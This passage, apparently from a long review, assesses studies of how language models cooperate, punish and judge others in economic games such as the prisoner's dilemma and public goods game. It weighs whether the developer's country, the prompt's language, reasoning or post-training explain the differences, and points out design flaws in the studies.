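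Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 39.8%, but a good part of this 32-point gap could be due to their opponents. Opus was responding to cooperation 72% of the time and Haiku only 50%. If both had faced opponents who cooperated half the time, and had responded to cooperation and defection at the same rates as before, Opus would have cooperated about 49% of the time after the first round and Haiku about 37%, a gap of 12 points. This calculation probably corrects too much, since a cooperative model also gets more cooperation out of opponents such as tit-for-tat.

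*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* reports on a 2026 experiment in which the opponent also affected cooperation. The experiment used all 276 possible pairings of 23 models, including each model with itself. The games included a five-round public goods game in which the pot grew by 30%. Pairs of similar models cooperated more, so a model's cooperation rate depends partly on which other models a researcher includes.

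The samples for the more capable models are also small. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of 35.7% comes from 56 games and has a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 46%. Affonso's paper also describes 54,560 trials with cheaper models and about 3,300 with more capable ones, but gives a total of 51,906. The counts for individual models add up to that total, so the mistake is probably in the description of the design.

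### Changes from one generation to the next

Comparing successive models from the same developer keeps the country constant. Cooperation fell sharply across OpenAI's Mini models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Affonso's series also includes the smaller Nano models and ends with GPT-5 Nano at 1.5%. Part of the 49-point decline across that series may come from the Nano models' size, but cooperation fell 44 points among the Mini models alone.

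Google's Flash models moved in the opposite direction, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3. These OpenAI and Google models all played against the same pool of opponents, so differences in opponents can't explain much of the change.

The rates for more capable models also changed between versions, though they come from far fewer games. OpenAI's rate rose from 23.0% for GPT-5.3 to 48.4% for GPT-5.4, while Google's fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both shifts exceed the 11-point difference between the average cheaper American model and the average Chinese one.

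This is strong evidence against using the developer's country to predict how a model will cooperate. OpenAI and Google may well have changed their pretraining corpora between versions, but American culture cannot have changed nearly as much in that time. If that culture largely determined how their models cooperate, the two companies' models should not have moved so far in opposite directions. Culture could still have a small effect, but it would be very hard to detect among changes this large.

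Affonso attributes the differences in cooperation mainly to post-training, because the models behaved much more alike in games of coordination and competition. In coordination games, for example, they matched their partner's choice in 62% to 85% of rounds. Affonso reasons that all developers train on similar mathematical and logical text, which would give their models similar strategic skill, and that their different post-training methods then produce different levels of cooperation.

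This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Affonso tested no base models, so the results don't show how cooperative the models were before post-training. The developers' corpora could also differ in ways that affect cooperation but not strategic skill. Affonso acknowledges that such observational data cannot identify the cause.

The evidence for a consistent developer style comes mostly from Anthropic's models. When Affonso compared the wording of models' explanations, Anthropic's models clearly resembled each other, and they mentioned fairness and mutual benefit two to three times as often as other developers' models did. OpenAI's models tended to sound more like other companies' models than like each other. A model's developer is therefore only a somewhat better guide to its style than the developer's country.

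### The effect of reasoning before answering

Many recent models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested whether this makes them less cooperative. They compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from five families, two of them Chinese, running 100 trials per model in each of six games.

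In Li and Shirado's public goods game, four players each have 100 points and must contribute all or none of them. The experimenter doubles the pot and splits it equally, so a player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 of them back. Li and Shirado did not tell the models whether there would be more rounds. The table lists how often models cooperated in two of the games and punished in two others, first without reasoning and then with it.

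| Models | Country | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Punishing a selfish partner | Punishing as a bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | United States | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 13% → 4% | 98% → 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Thinking | United States | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 100% → 74% | 100% → 81% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | United States | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 92% → 74% | 97% → 100% |
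| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | China | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 90% → 79% | 95% → 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | China | 100% → 0% | 64% → 0% | 96% → 57% | 100% → 59% |

Reasoning reduced cooperation in every family, though only slightly for Claude. The same happened in the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of 100 points to give away. Qwen, for example, gave an average of 50 points without reasoning and 10 with it.

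The Claude and Qwen comparisons are the best controlled because each turns reasoning on or off within a single family release. The other three compare separately released models, which Li and Shirado assumed had similar training data. They also tested GPT-4o on its own. It contributed in 96% of public goods games when it answered directly, but in only 33% when the prompt asked for fifteen steps of reasoning. Both conditions used the same model, so its corpus and post-training can't explain the difference.

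One result hints at a national pattern. Without reasoning, the American models contributed in at least 96% of public goods games, compared with 64% for Qwen and 23% for DeepSeek. But these are only two Chinese models, and in the prisoner's dilemma Qwen always cooperated while DeepSeek almost never did. The pattern also largely disappears with reasoning, because two of the three American models then contributed rarely too.

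Reasoning had a much smaller effect in Affonso's games. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated at nearly the same rate with and without it, and DeepSeek R1 cooperated somewhat more than V3. This is probably because most of Affonso's games had ten rounds. Cooperating early in a long game can earn a player more later, so a model that reasons about its own earnings may still cooperate.

The final round shows when cooperation is strategic in this way, because nobody can reward or punish a player afterwards. Two American models behaved very differently in it. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine but never in round ten, the last. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, whereas people typically do so 10% to 20% of the time. Affonso suggests that Opus may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may just not tend to work backwards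 from the end of the game.

Li and Shirado also had groups of four models play ten rounds of their public goods game. Groups of only GPT-4o averaged 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of only o1. In mixed groups, o1 at first earned more than GPT-4o by free riding, but GPT-4o then contributed less as well. A few uncooperative models can therefore reduce the cooperation of others, much as free riders do in human groups.

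### Punishing selfish players

In one of Li and Shirado's punishment games, the model has given 50 of its 100 points to a partner who gave nothing back. It can then give up some of its own points to remove 30 of the partner's. In another game, the model is a bystander who watches one player take 30 points from a second player, who loses 50 as a result. It can then give up some of its own points to remove 30 from the first player.

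Models in all five families punished a selfish partner less often with reasoning than without it. As bystanders, the OpenAI, Google and Qwen models also punished less with reasoning, but the DeepSeek and Claude models punished slightly more, reaching 100%.

In a third game, the ultimatum game, each model set the lowest share of 100 points it would accept. The average minimum ranged from about 7 points for o1 to 28 for Qwen without reasoning. Reasoning again had opposite effects on the two Chinese families, raising DeepSeek's minimum from 10 to 22 points and lowering Qwen's from 28 to 21.

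GPT-4o is the clearest outlier. It punished a selfish partner in only 13% of trials, while the other four non-reasoning models, American and Chinese, did so in at least 90%. As a bystander, however, GPT-4o punished in 98% of trials, so testing it in only one of these roles would have been misleading about how readily it punishes.

The design has two weaknesses. All the prompts were in English, and in the two-option games, Option A was always the choice to cooperate or punish. A model that tends to pick the first option would therefore look both generous and strict. The games also can't measure antisocial punishment, because none of them lets a model punish someone who has been generous.

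### Newer models

In single-round games, many newer models defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four games, including a three-player public goods game. In the basic versions, all six defected throughout, whether or not they used reasoning. They cooperated much more when the researchers changed the rules, for instance by letting players sign contracts that promised payments for cooperating.

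In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) built on the same prompts and chose nine models partly for their countries of origin. Six were American (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20, Gemma 4 31B and the much older GPT-4o) and three were Chinese (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.5 27B). In an ordinary single-round prisoner's dilemma, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

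The models may still have different attitudes to cooperation despite this near-uniform result. The researchers instructed them to maximise their own points, and defecting is the correct way to do that in a single round. If nearly every model defects, the game can't be used to detect differences between them, cultural or otherwise. The researchers also collected only ten answers for each decision.

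The models did differ when the prompt described how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own. Kundu and colleagues raised the stated similarity from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. As it rose, DeepSeek, Kimi and Google's Gemma switched abruptly from defecting to cooperating, while Gemini and Grok changed more gradually. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, and Claude cooperated most at 80% similarity but not at all at 90% or 100%. Gemma therefore behaved more like DeepSeek and Kimi, which are Chinese models, than like Gemini, Google's other model.

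Games with repeated rounds can produce the opposite result. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares open models with people who played with either a fixed partner or changing ones. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with fixed partners and 28.5% with changing ones. A Qwen model cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Google's Gemma did so at least 88% of the time. Microsoft's Phi cooperated in 28% of rounds with fixed partners and 50% with changing ones, the reverse of the human pattern. Qwen models can thus appear to cooperate fully or defect consistently, depending on the version and the game.

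Some evidence also suggests that newer models are becoming more alike. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that overall cooperation rates differed less among reasoning models than among the previous generation. The reasoning models' decisions also depended more on the other player's strategy. If this trend continues, differences in overall cooperation may become harder to find, and comparing how models respond to particular kinds of behaviour may be more informative.

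### Comparing Chinese developers with each other

*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) directly tested whether Chinese models behave alike, using DeepSeek V4 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1. Each model wrote complete strategies for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma instead of choosing moves one at a time. For each style of prompt, it wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which GPT-5.4 Mini turned into code.

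The strategies then competed in a simulated population of twelve players, with four of each attitude. The simulation repeatedly replaced a player with a copy of another, with higher earners more likely to be copied, until all twelve had the same attitude. Under the standard prompt, all twelve players ended up aggressive in 1% of the 500 runs for Qwen3-Max and in 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Four of the six pairwise differences between the Chinese developers were statistically significant. But the Chinese models averaged 5.0%, the same as the Western models in earlier work.

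Cooperative strategies won most often in six of twelve combinations of Chinese model and prompt style, compared with nine of twelve for the Western models. The difference is not significant (p = 0.21), and it disappeared when Zúñiga Bolívar used another model to write the code, which raised the Chinese figure to nine. The comparison is also weak because in the earlier work each developer's own model converted its strategies into code.

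The measure is also rather indirect, because the prompt told each model which attitude to give a strategy. The results reflect how well a model's aggressive strategies compete, rather than whether the model would choose to be aggressive. The equal averages are therefore weak evidence that Chinese and Western models are equally cooperative. The differences between the Chinese developers are more convincing, since the same model converted all their strategies, and they show that judging a country by one or two companies could be misleading.

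## Whom language models punish, and how often

In Li and Shirado's games, models could punish only selfish players. Teo had models play the 2008 game, in which they could also punish generous players, as students in some cities had done.

### The 2008 game with one family of models

Teo used post-trained Qwen 2.5 models in six sizes, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. Each group consisted of four copies of one model, and Teo ran 24 groups to match the 96 students in St. Gallen. After each round of contributions, Teo showed every player what it and the other three had put in the pot and asked it to assign punishment points.

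The table gives average final-round contributions, out of 20 tokens, and the targeting slope, which is positive if high contributors received more punishment. The last column is the correlation between the punishment a player received in one round and the punishment it assigned in the next.

| Model size | Final round, no punishment | Final round, with punishment | Slope, all rounds | Slope, round one | Retaliation |
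|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

Three of the six models punished generous players more than stingy ones, which students did not do in any of the 2008 cities. A slope of 0.62 means that a player who gave all 20 tokens would receive about 12 more points of punishment than a player who gave nothing. The 32B model punished low contributors more than high contributors, as students in most cities did.

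The slopes of the 14B and 32B models differ by 0.66, while those of the sixteen cities span only about 0.10. Both models have the same developer and training corpus. If the 32B model had come from an American company, the gap could easily have been mistaken for a cultural difference.

This doesn't rule out cultural influence. A larger model may learn more from the same text, including its norms, so size and culture could interact.

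The smaller models may also understand the game poorly. When Teo told the models what the other players would give, the 1.5B model raised its own contribution by only 0.12 to 0.23 tokens for each extra token from the others, depending on how much randomness the settings allowed. The 32B model, the one that punished low contributors, responded most, raising its contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens, close to the 0.5 to 0.7 that Teo cites for human conditional cooperators.

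Alibaba's next-generation models, *Qwen3-8B* and *Qwen3-14B*, never paid to punish anyone in a public goods game in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026). Their targeting slope is therefore zero, compared with 0.41 for the older 14B model. The two experiments also differ in other ways, which may explain part of the gap.

### How far to trust the slopes

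Teo concludes that the models with the strongest antisocial pattern show it from the first round, before anyone has punished anyone. This is true of the 1.5B and 14B models. But the 7B model, which has the second-highest slope overall, had a slope of −0.54 in round one, meaning it punished low contributors more. Either something in the later rounds reversed its behaviour or the first-round figure is mostly noise. Teo gives the slopes without standard errors, so it is hard to tell which.

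The slopes also changed a lot when Teo renamed the punishment points "deduction points", "fees" or just "points" but kept the payoffs the same. Teo therefore treats the targeting result as a secondary observation that needs replication.

A further problem is that Teo's program scored a reply as zero punishment whenever it could not find a number in it. Teo argues that this lowers the measured amount of punishment but hardly affects the slopes. That seems too optimistic, because random zeros pull a slope towards zero. If half of a model's replies were unreadable, its slope would be about half as steep. The flat slopes of the 0.5B and 3B models could mean that they punished everyone alike, that they rarely punished, or that the program often failed to read their replies.

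The prompt itself may also explain some of the positive slopes. The punishment prompt that Teo prints lists the contributions but does not repeat that the pot pays everyone. Without that information, a model has little basis for treating a large contribution as generous. A small model might simply respond to larger contributions with larger numbers of punishment points. If each of the three other players assigned a target punishment points equal to half the target's contribution, the slope would be 1.5, close to the 1.5B model's 1.41 in round one. Teo did not test this explanation, but it would be easy to check with a prompt that listed what each player kept instead of what they gave.

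### Whether punishment raised contributions

The option to punish lowered final-round contributions at every model size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Teo contrasts this with a rise of about 12 tokens in people, from 3.0 to 15.2. However, that figure describes people in places where punishment works well. Among students in Athens and Riyadh, the option to punish did not raise contributions either.

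The size of the drop depends heavily on the prompt's wording. The contributions in the table come from the "deduction" version. When the prompt used "fees", the 7B model ended at 16.03 tokens, slightly more than without punishment. When it used "points", the 14B model ended at 5.92, less than half of what it gave without punishment.

Teo attributes the drop to the cost of punishment rather than to its name, because harsher names did not consistently lower contributions. But the cost was the same under all four names, so it can't explain why the 14B model gave almost 5 more tokens when the mechanism was called "punishment" than when it was called "points".

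*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* found a similar failure in a broader set of eleven models. Contributions tended to fall further in models that spent more on punishment (a rank correlation of −0.84). This resembles the 2008 result that cities with more antisocial punishment cooperated less, but the figure for models covers all punishment, whoever the target was. Falling contributions could also have increased punishment, by giving players more to punish.

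### Retaliation

Teo found almost none of the retaliation that may explain the differences between cities in 2008. The correlations between punishment received and punishment assigned in the next round lie between −0.13 and 0.12. But the punishment prompt, as printed, contains only the current round's contributions. If the models received nothing else at that stage, they could not retaliate, because they had no information about any punishment they had received.

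Some models retaliate when they can see who punished them. In lechmazur's *PGG-Bench*, 18 models played a ten-round public goods game in groups of five. Each player could spend up to 10 tokens a round to punish one other player, who generally lost three times as much. GPT-4.5 and two Claude Sonnet models often punished whoever had punished them in the previous round, while some other models rarely did.

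Spending on punishment ranged from about 1% of tokens for several models to 20% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Without the public messages that players could send each round, punishment more than doubled, but models retaliated about as often.

In one message, Claude 3.5 Sonnet explicitly described antisocial punishment: "I punished you for overcontributing which disrupts group stability." This is a single example from hundreds of matches, so it can't be used to estimate how common such punishment was. The prompt also told players to finish with more tokens than the others, which gave them a reason to punish anyone who was ahead, whether or not that player had been generous.

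*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes two earlier experiments that are similarly hard to interpret. In one, the researchers told agents to be highly bold and vengeful, and in two of ten runs nearly all the agents cheated and punished those who had punished cheating. This punishment is antisocial, but the instruction to be vengeful may well have produced it. In the other, Claude used costly punishment sparingly and scored somewhat higher with it, while agents running Gemini, which like Claude is an American model, punished so much that they lost resources.

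### Rewarding instead of punishing

Models that can reward as well as punish each other mostly reward. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds together. In each round, players first chose between a group that allowed punishments and rewards and a group that allowed neither. They then contributed up to 20 tokens to their group's pot, which grew by 60% before the group's members shared it equally.

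Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend. A token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and a token spent on punishment took 3 from the target. The prompts did not tell the models what to aim for. The human figures come from an experiment by Gürerk and others that offered the same choice of groups.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
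|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100.0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |

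People punished more often than they rewarded, and every model did the opposite. Llama used hardly any punishment but still contributed about as much as people did.

OpenAI's models cover the entire range, from 0.00 to 0.88, and DeepSeek V3, the only Chinese model, has almost the same figure as Meta's Llama. The figure for o3-mini alone went from 0.22 to 0.88 as its reasoning setting rose. The 0.88 and the figure for o1-preview each come from a single run, while the others are averages of five.

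The ratio partly depends on how many free riders there are to punish. GPT-4o, Llama and DeepSeek V3 had none by the researchers' definition, a contribution of 5 tokens or less, so their groups offered few obvious targets. This can't be the whole explanation, because 69% of o1-mini's contributions met that definition and it still rewarded more than it punished. (Many of those free riders had chosen the group without sanctions, where nobody could punish them.)

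The models' stated reasons suggest some caution about punishing. Among the models whose cooperation grew over time, about 31% of the explanations for rewards and punishments mentioned avoiding retaliation. Llama wrote about rewarding everyone equally to keep the group cooperative. Piedrahita and colleagues also varied the payoffs and wording for Llama and o1-mini and found that contribution levels stayed mostly the same, but they do not report whether the preference for rewards persisted.

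Models also seem reluctant to set up rules that let players punish each other. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed and wrote their own rules in 30 runs across three environments. They often proposed penalties, but only ones that the simulation or an overseer would apply, and they never proposed that one agent pay to punish another.

This preference plausibly comes from post-training, since developers train assistants to be encouraging and to avoid harm. Piedrahita and colleagues tested no base models, though, so their results can't confirm this. The models may also have recognised the experiment. *In Search of Machine Normativity* points out that the prompt calls it a "public goods game", a phrase that probably appears many times in the models' training text.

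A ratio of punishments to rewards does not show who received them, which is the main gap when comparing cultures. Two models could both punish rarely, even if one punishes free riders and the other punishes the most generous player.

### Punishing an unfair stranger

Models punish more than people do when they are bystanders with no option to reward. *Outraged AI* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 model agents with 1,159 adults in a game where one player divides 30 points with another, keeping between 15 and 20. An observer with 10 points can accept the division or give up between 0 and 9 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. The agents were repeated runs of only four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and o3-mini, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1.

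All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing (the chance of punishing divided by the chance of not punishing) were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for R1. The figure for V3 is unclear because the paper gives a coefficient and an odds ratio that do not match.

People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as punishing became more expensive. The models applied something close to a fixed rule, punishing much more for a 16–14 split than for an equal one but hardly any more for 20–10 than for 16–14. Cost generally affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing was expensive.

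Part of the gap comes from asking agents and people, before they decided, to rate how pleasant and how intense their emotional state was. When Wu and colleagues dropped this question in a second experiment, punishment fell, and it fell further in GPT-3.5, V3 and R1 than in people. The main experiment therefore exaggerates how much more than people these three models punish in an ordinary version of the game. The ratings predicted the models' choices well, but a model writes these numbers when asked, so they are poor evidence that it feels anything.

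The emotion rating best predicted the decisions of the two reasoning models, o3-mini and R1, while the fairness of the split best predicted those of GPT-3.5 and V3. The reasoning models also responded to cost more like people did. The models therefore didn't divide neatly by company, and although the sample is small, with two models from each country, it shows no sign of a Chinese or an American style of punishing.

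These results are compatible with the preference for rewards in Piedrahita and colleagues' game. There, a model could encourage others without hurting anyone, and its choices could affect later play over 15 rounds. Here, it made a single choice to punish or do nothing after seeing either a clearly unfair split or a fair one. Nobody here gave away more than half, so these results can't show how models treat unusual generosity.

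### Judging people who help or refuse to help

A model can also label someone bad without paying to punish them. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short scenarios in which one person helps another or refuses to. Each scenario stated whether the model had previously judged the recipient good or bad. The model then had to call the potential helper "good" or "bad".

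When the recipient was good, nearly all the models approved of helping and disapproved of refusing. The main exception was Llama 2 7B, which called people who refused good 85% of the time. The models differed much more over bad recipients, as the table shows. Where a developer has several models, the table gives the lowest and highest figures.

| Developer | Country | Models | "Good" for helping a bad person | "Good" for refusing a bad person |
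|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | China | 2 | 100% | 20.6–30.2% |
| DeepSeek | China | 2 | 83.8–100% | 30.0–68.4% |
| Mistral | France | 2 | 98.3–98.9% | 10.7–35.8% |
| Anthropic | United States | 2 | 95.6–99.6% | 13.5–62.1% |
| Google | United States | 4 | 46.1–99.3% | 0.7–73.4% |
| Meta | United States | 4 | 26.5–100% | 1.3–83.5% |
| Microsoft | United States | 2 | 100% | 3.0–52.9% |
| OpenAI | United States | 2 | 99.7–100% | 31.1–68.5% |
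| xAI | United States | 1 | 72.3% | 50.6% |

These judgements don't group by country. On average, the American models approved of refusing a bad person 46% of the time, the Chinese models 37% and the French models 23%, but every Chinese and French figure falls within the American range. Most developers' models also differ from each other. Meta's span 82 percentage points, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku approved of refusing 13.5% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 62.1%.

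Model generation and size are better guides than country of origin. In the OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral pairs, the newer, larger or more capable model was always more willing to excuse someone for refusing to help a bad person. The same shift appears in American, Chinese and French models. Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models are exceptions.

Llama 3.3 70B comes closest to condemning generosity, since it rated people who helped a bad person as good only 26.5% of the time. This is still quite different from antisocial punishment, because the rating depended on who received the help. Judging people this way can even support cooperation. When Pires and colleagues simulated populations that adopted each model's judgements, Llama 3.3's produced the most cooperation if everyone shared the same opinion of each person, but almost none if people formed their opinions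 privately.

The averages for three of the models are less reliable than they look. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to call a person good or bad, particularly when that person had refused to help, and Llama 2 13B often gave answers that the researchers' program could not classify. Pires and colleagues left these replies out, so the three models' averages cover only the scenarios they judged clearly.

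The scenarios used names typical of the West, East Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, and the Middle East and North Africa. Changing the names' region shifted the models' average judgements by up to almost 10 percentage points. The situation had a larger effect. The models were almost 40 percentage points less likely to excuse a refusal when the scenario described a concrete need, such as money for food, and stated what the helper would give up and what the help would achieve.

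## Changing the prompt: another language or an assigned nationality

Researchers can also keep the same model and change only the prompt. They have mostly done this by translating a game into another language or telling the model to answer as someone from a particular country.

Translating a prompt could bring out cultural differences. If people who write in Arabic describe sharing and revenge differently from people who write in French, a model trained on both languages might play more like an Arabic speaker when the game is described in Arabic. But it could also play differently because it performs less well in Arabic, or because the translation changed the meaning of the rules.

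### A prisoner's dilemma in five languages

The largest experiment of this kind is Han and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemma. In its newest version, the five models made 200,000 decisions. Two copies of the same model played each ten-round game. In each round, each player received 2 penalty points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received none and the cooperator received 10.

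Han and colleagues ran the game on ten payoff scales, multiplying all the penalties by a number between 0.01 and 1,000. This doesn't change which choice is best. The table shows how often each model cooperated in each language, averaged over the ten scales.

| Model | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 43% | 24% | 57% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 66% | 57% | 55% | 46% |
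| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 71% | 73% | 76% | 71% | 84% |
| Qwen3 235B | 46% | 37% | 47% | 46% | 42% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 80% | 84% | 60% | 59% |
| Average | 62% | 60% | 57% | 58% | 55% |

Some of the differences between languages are large, but their direction depends on the model. Claude cooperated least in Vietnamese, while Grok cooperated most in Vietnamese. GPT cooperated least in Arabic, while Gemini cooperated most in Arabic. If Vietnamese text taught models a Vietnamese habit of cooperating or defecting, models trained on much the same Vietnamese web pages should have shifted the same way. Qwen, the only Chinese model, cooperated equally often in Chinese and English.

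The prompt's language on its own accounts for 1.5% of the variation in cooperation, compared with 45.4% for the choice of model. Another 17.0% comes from models reacting differently to the same language. An earlier version of the study, which tested three older models, concluded that the prompt's language mattered about as much as the choice of model. Han and colleagues now decline to attribute the language differences to culture.

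The averages also don't match how speakers of these languages play. In the 2008 games without punishment, students in the two Arabic-speaking cities contributed 8.8 tokens on average, students in Chengdu 8.0 and students in the three English-speaking cities 7.0. The models cooperated most in English and least in Arabic. This comparison is rough, because the games differ and language is a poor guide to cooperation among people too. Students in Boston, for example, contributed nearly twice as much as students in Melbourne.

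In the Arabic and Chinese prompts, the player is mistakenly told to maximise a reward instead of minimising a penalty. A model that treated the penalties as rewards would do better by cooperating whatever the other player did, since it would get 10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0. This mistake could explain why Claude cooperated most in Chinese, but not why GPT and Grok cooperated least in Arabic and Chinese. The prompts come from FAIRGAME, a published framework for running such games, so other studies that use it may have the same problem.

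Unreadable answers could also create false differences between languages. The program recorded a defection if it could not read a model's reply after three attempts, so a model that often answered in an unreadable form in Vietnamese would look uncooperative. Han and colleagues set a tolerance of 2% for such failures. If the runs stayed within it, unreadable answers would explain little of a gap as large as Claude's.

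Every player in the table was also told either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", so the table doesn't show how the models play by default. These instructions sometimes had the opposite effect. Qwen cooperated 7% of the time when told it was cooperative and 80% of the time when told it was selfish. The prompt describes two prisoners under interrogation, and Han and colleagues suspect that Qwen took "cooperative" to mean helping the interrogators.

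Even the units of the payoffs affected the results. Grok cooperated 27% of the time on the smallest payoff scale and 91% of the time when the basic penalties were doubled. That 64-point gap is much larger than the 25-point gap between Grok's most and least cooperative languages. Since a change of units should make no difference, a moderate gap between two languages is weak evidence of a cultural effect.

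### A public goods game in English and Vietnamese

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, an earlier study by many of the same researchers, includes a public goods game. Three copies of a model played ten rounds, and in each round every player either contributed 10 tokens or kept them. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and split it equally among the players. Each 10-token contribution therefore returned about 3.7, 6.7 or 9.7 tokens to the player who made it.

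The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. At first, players contributed roughly 40% to 60% of the time in both languages. Contributions then fell faster in Vietnamese and ended lower. Among players with a cooperative persona, the gap between the languages reached 29 percentage points. It was largest for GPT-4o, while Mistral contributed at almost the same rate in both. Players with a selfish persona hardly ever contributed in either language.

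The researchers are too confident in arguing that the difference is real because it remains after averaging over several runs. There were only eight runs for Claude, ten for Mistral and six for GPT-4o in each condition. One early free rider can lead the other two players to stop contributing, so a few such groups could produce a steep average decline.

The 2008 experiment had no Vietnamese city, so it is hard to say whether the direction matches how Vietnamese speakers play. But there is some evidence of misunderstanding. In the same study's prisoner's dilemma, Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to maximise its penalties instead of minimising them when the prompt was in Vietnamese and the numbers were small.

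Lower contributions in Vietnamese don't necessarily mean that the models understood less. The public goods prompt told players to maximise their own payoff, which in any single round means keeping the tokens, so the models may even have followed this instruction more closely in Vietnamese.

The study also shows how easily a cultural explanation can fit opposite results. Its main text and appendix give conflicting descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma data, at least one of which must be wrong. The main text reports the most unconditional defection with Arabic and Vietnamese prompts, and suggests that this may reflect cultural assumptions in the training data. The appendix reports the most unconditional defection in English and the most unconditional cooperation in Vietnamese, and links these to individualism and collectivism.

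### A shared fishery in Japanese

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated a fishing simulation by Piatti and others and added a Japanese version. Five copies of a model share a lake. Each month they privately decide how many tons of fish to catch, and then discuss the results. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but the lake collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. From a full lake, the group can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, which is 10 tons per player, or 120 over twelve months.

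Curvo and colleagues expected more cooperation in Japanese than in English, because Japanese culture emphasises group harmony, but found no significant difference. DeepSeek V3 preserved the lake for all twelve months in both languages, but its players caught 86 tons each in Japanese, compared with 119 in English. GPT-4o lasted eleven months in Japanese instead of twelve, but its players caught 87 tons each instead of 71. GPT-4o mini emptied the lake in the first month in both languages.

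This is only weak evidence that language makes no difference. Each model had only a handful of runs, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 did so well in English that they could hardly last any longer in Japanese. Curvo and colleagues used the machine translator DeepL and had a Japanese speaker check only part of the text. They acknowledge that a model trained mainly on Japanese text would be a better test.

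The hypothesis is also questionable, because a preference for harmony within one's own group may not lead to cooperation with anonymous players, and collectivist societies had more antisocial punishment in the 2008 experiment.

Changing the story in English had a much clearer effect than translating it. Curvo and colleagues wrote a version with the same mathematics in which housemates must remove rubbish before it makes their home unlivable. Five models that had failed the fishing version, including GPT-4o mini, lasted all twelve months in the rubbish version. GPT-4o mini also lasted twelve months in the fishing version when the prompt pointed out what would happen if everyone took too much.

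### Weaker command of a language

A model may understand some languages less well than others. GPT-3's pretraining data, for example, was mostly English, with only 1.8% French, 0.10% Chinese, 0.04% Vietnamese and 0.03% Arabic, according to *Beyond English* (2025).

Average cooperation in Han and colleagues' experiment follows exactly this order, from 62% in English to 55% in Arabic. This is only weak evidence that models cooperate less in languages they know less well, because the differences between the averages are small and the newer models' training data may have a different mix of languages. Individual models also depart from the order, since Gemini cooperated most in Arabic and Qwen least in French.

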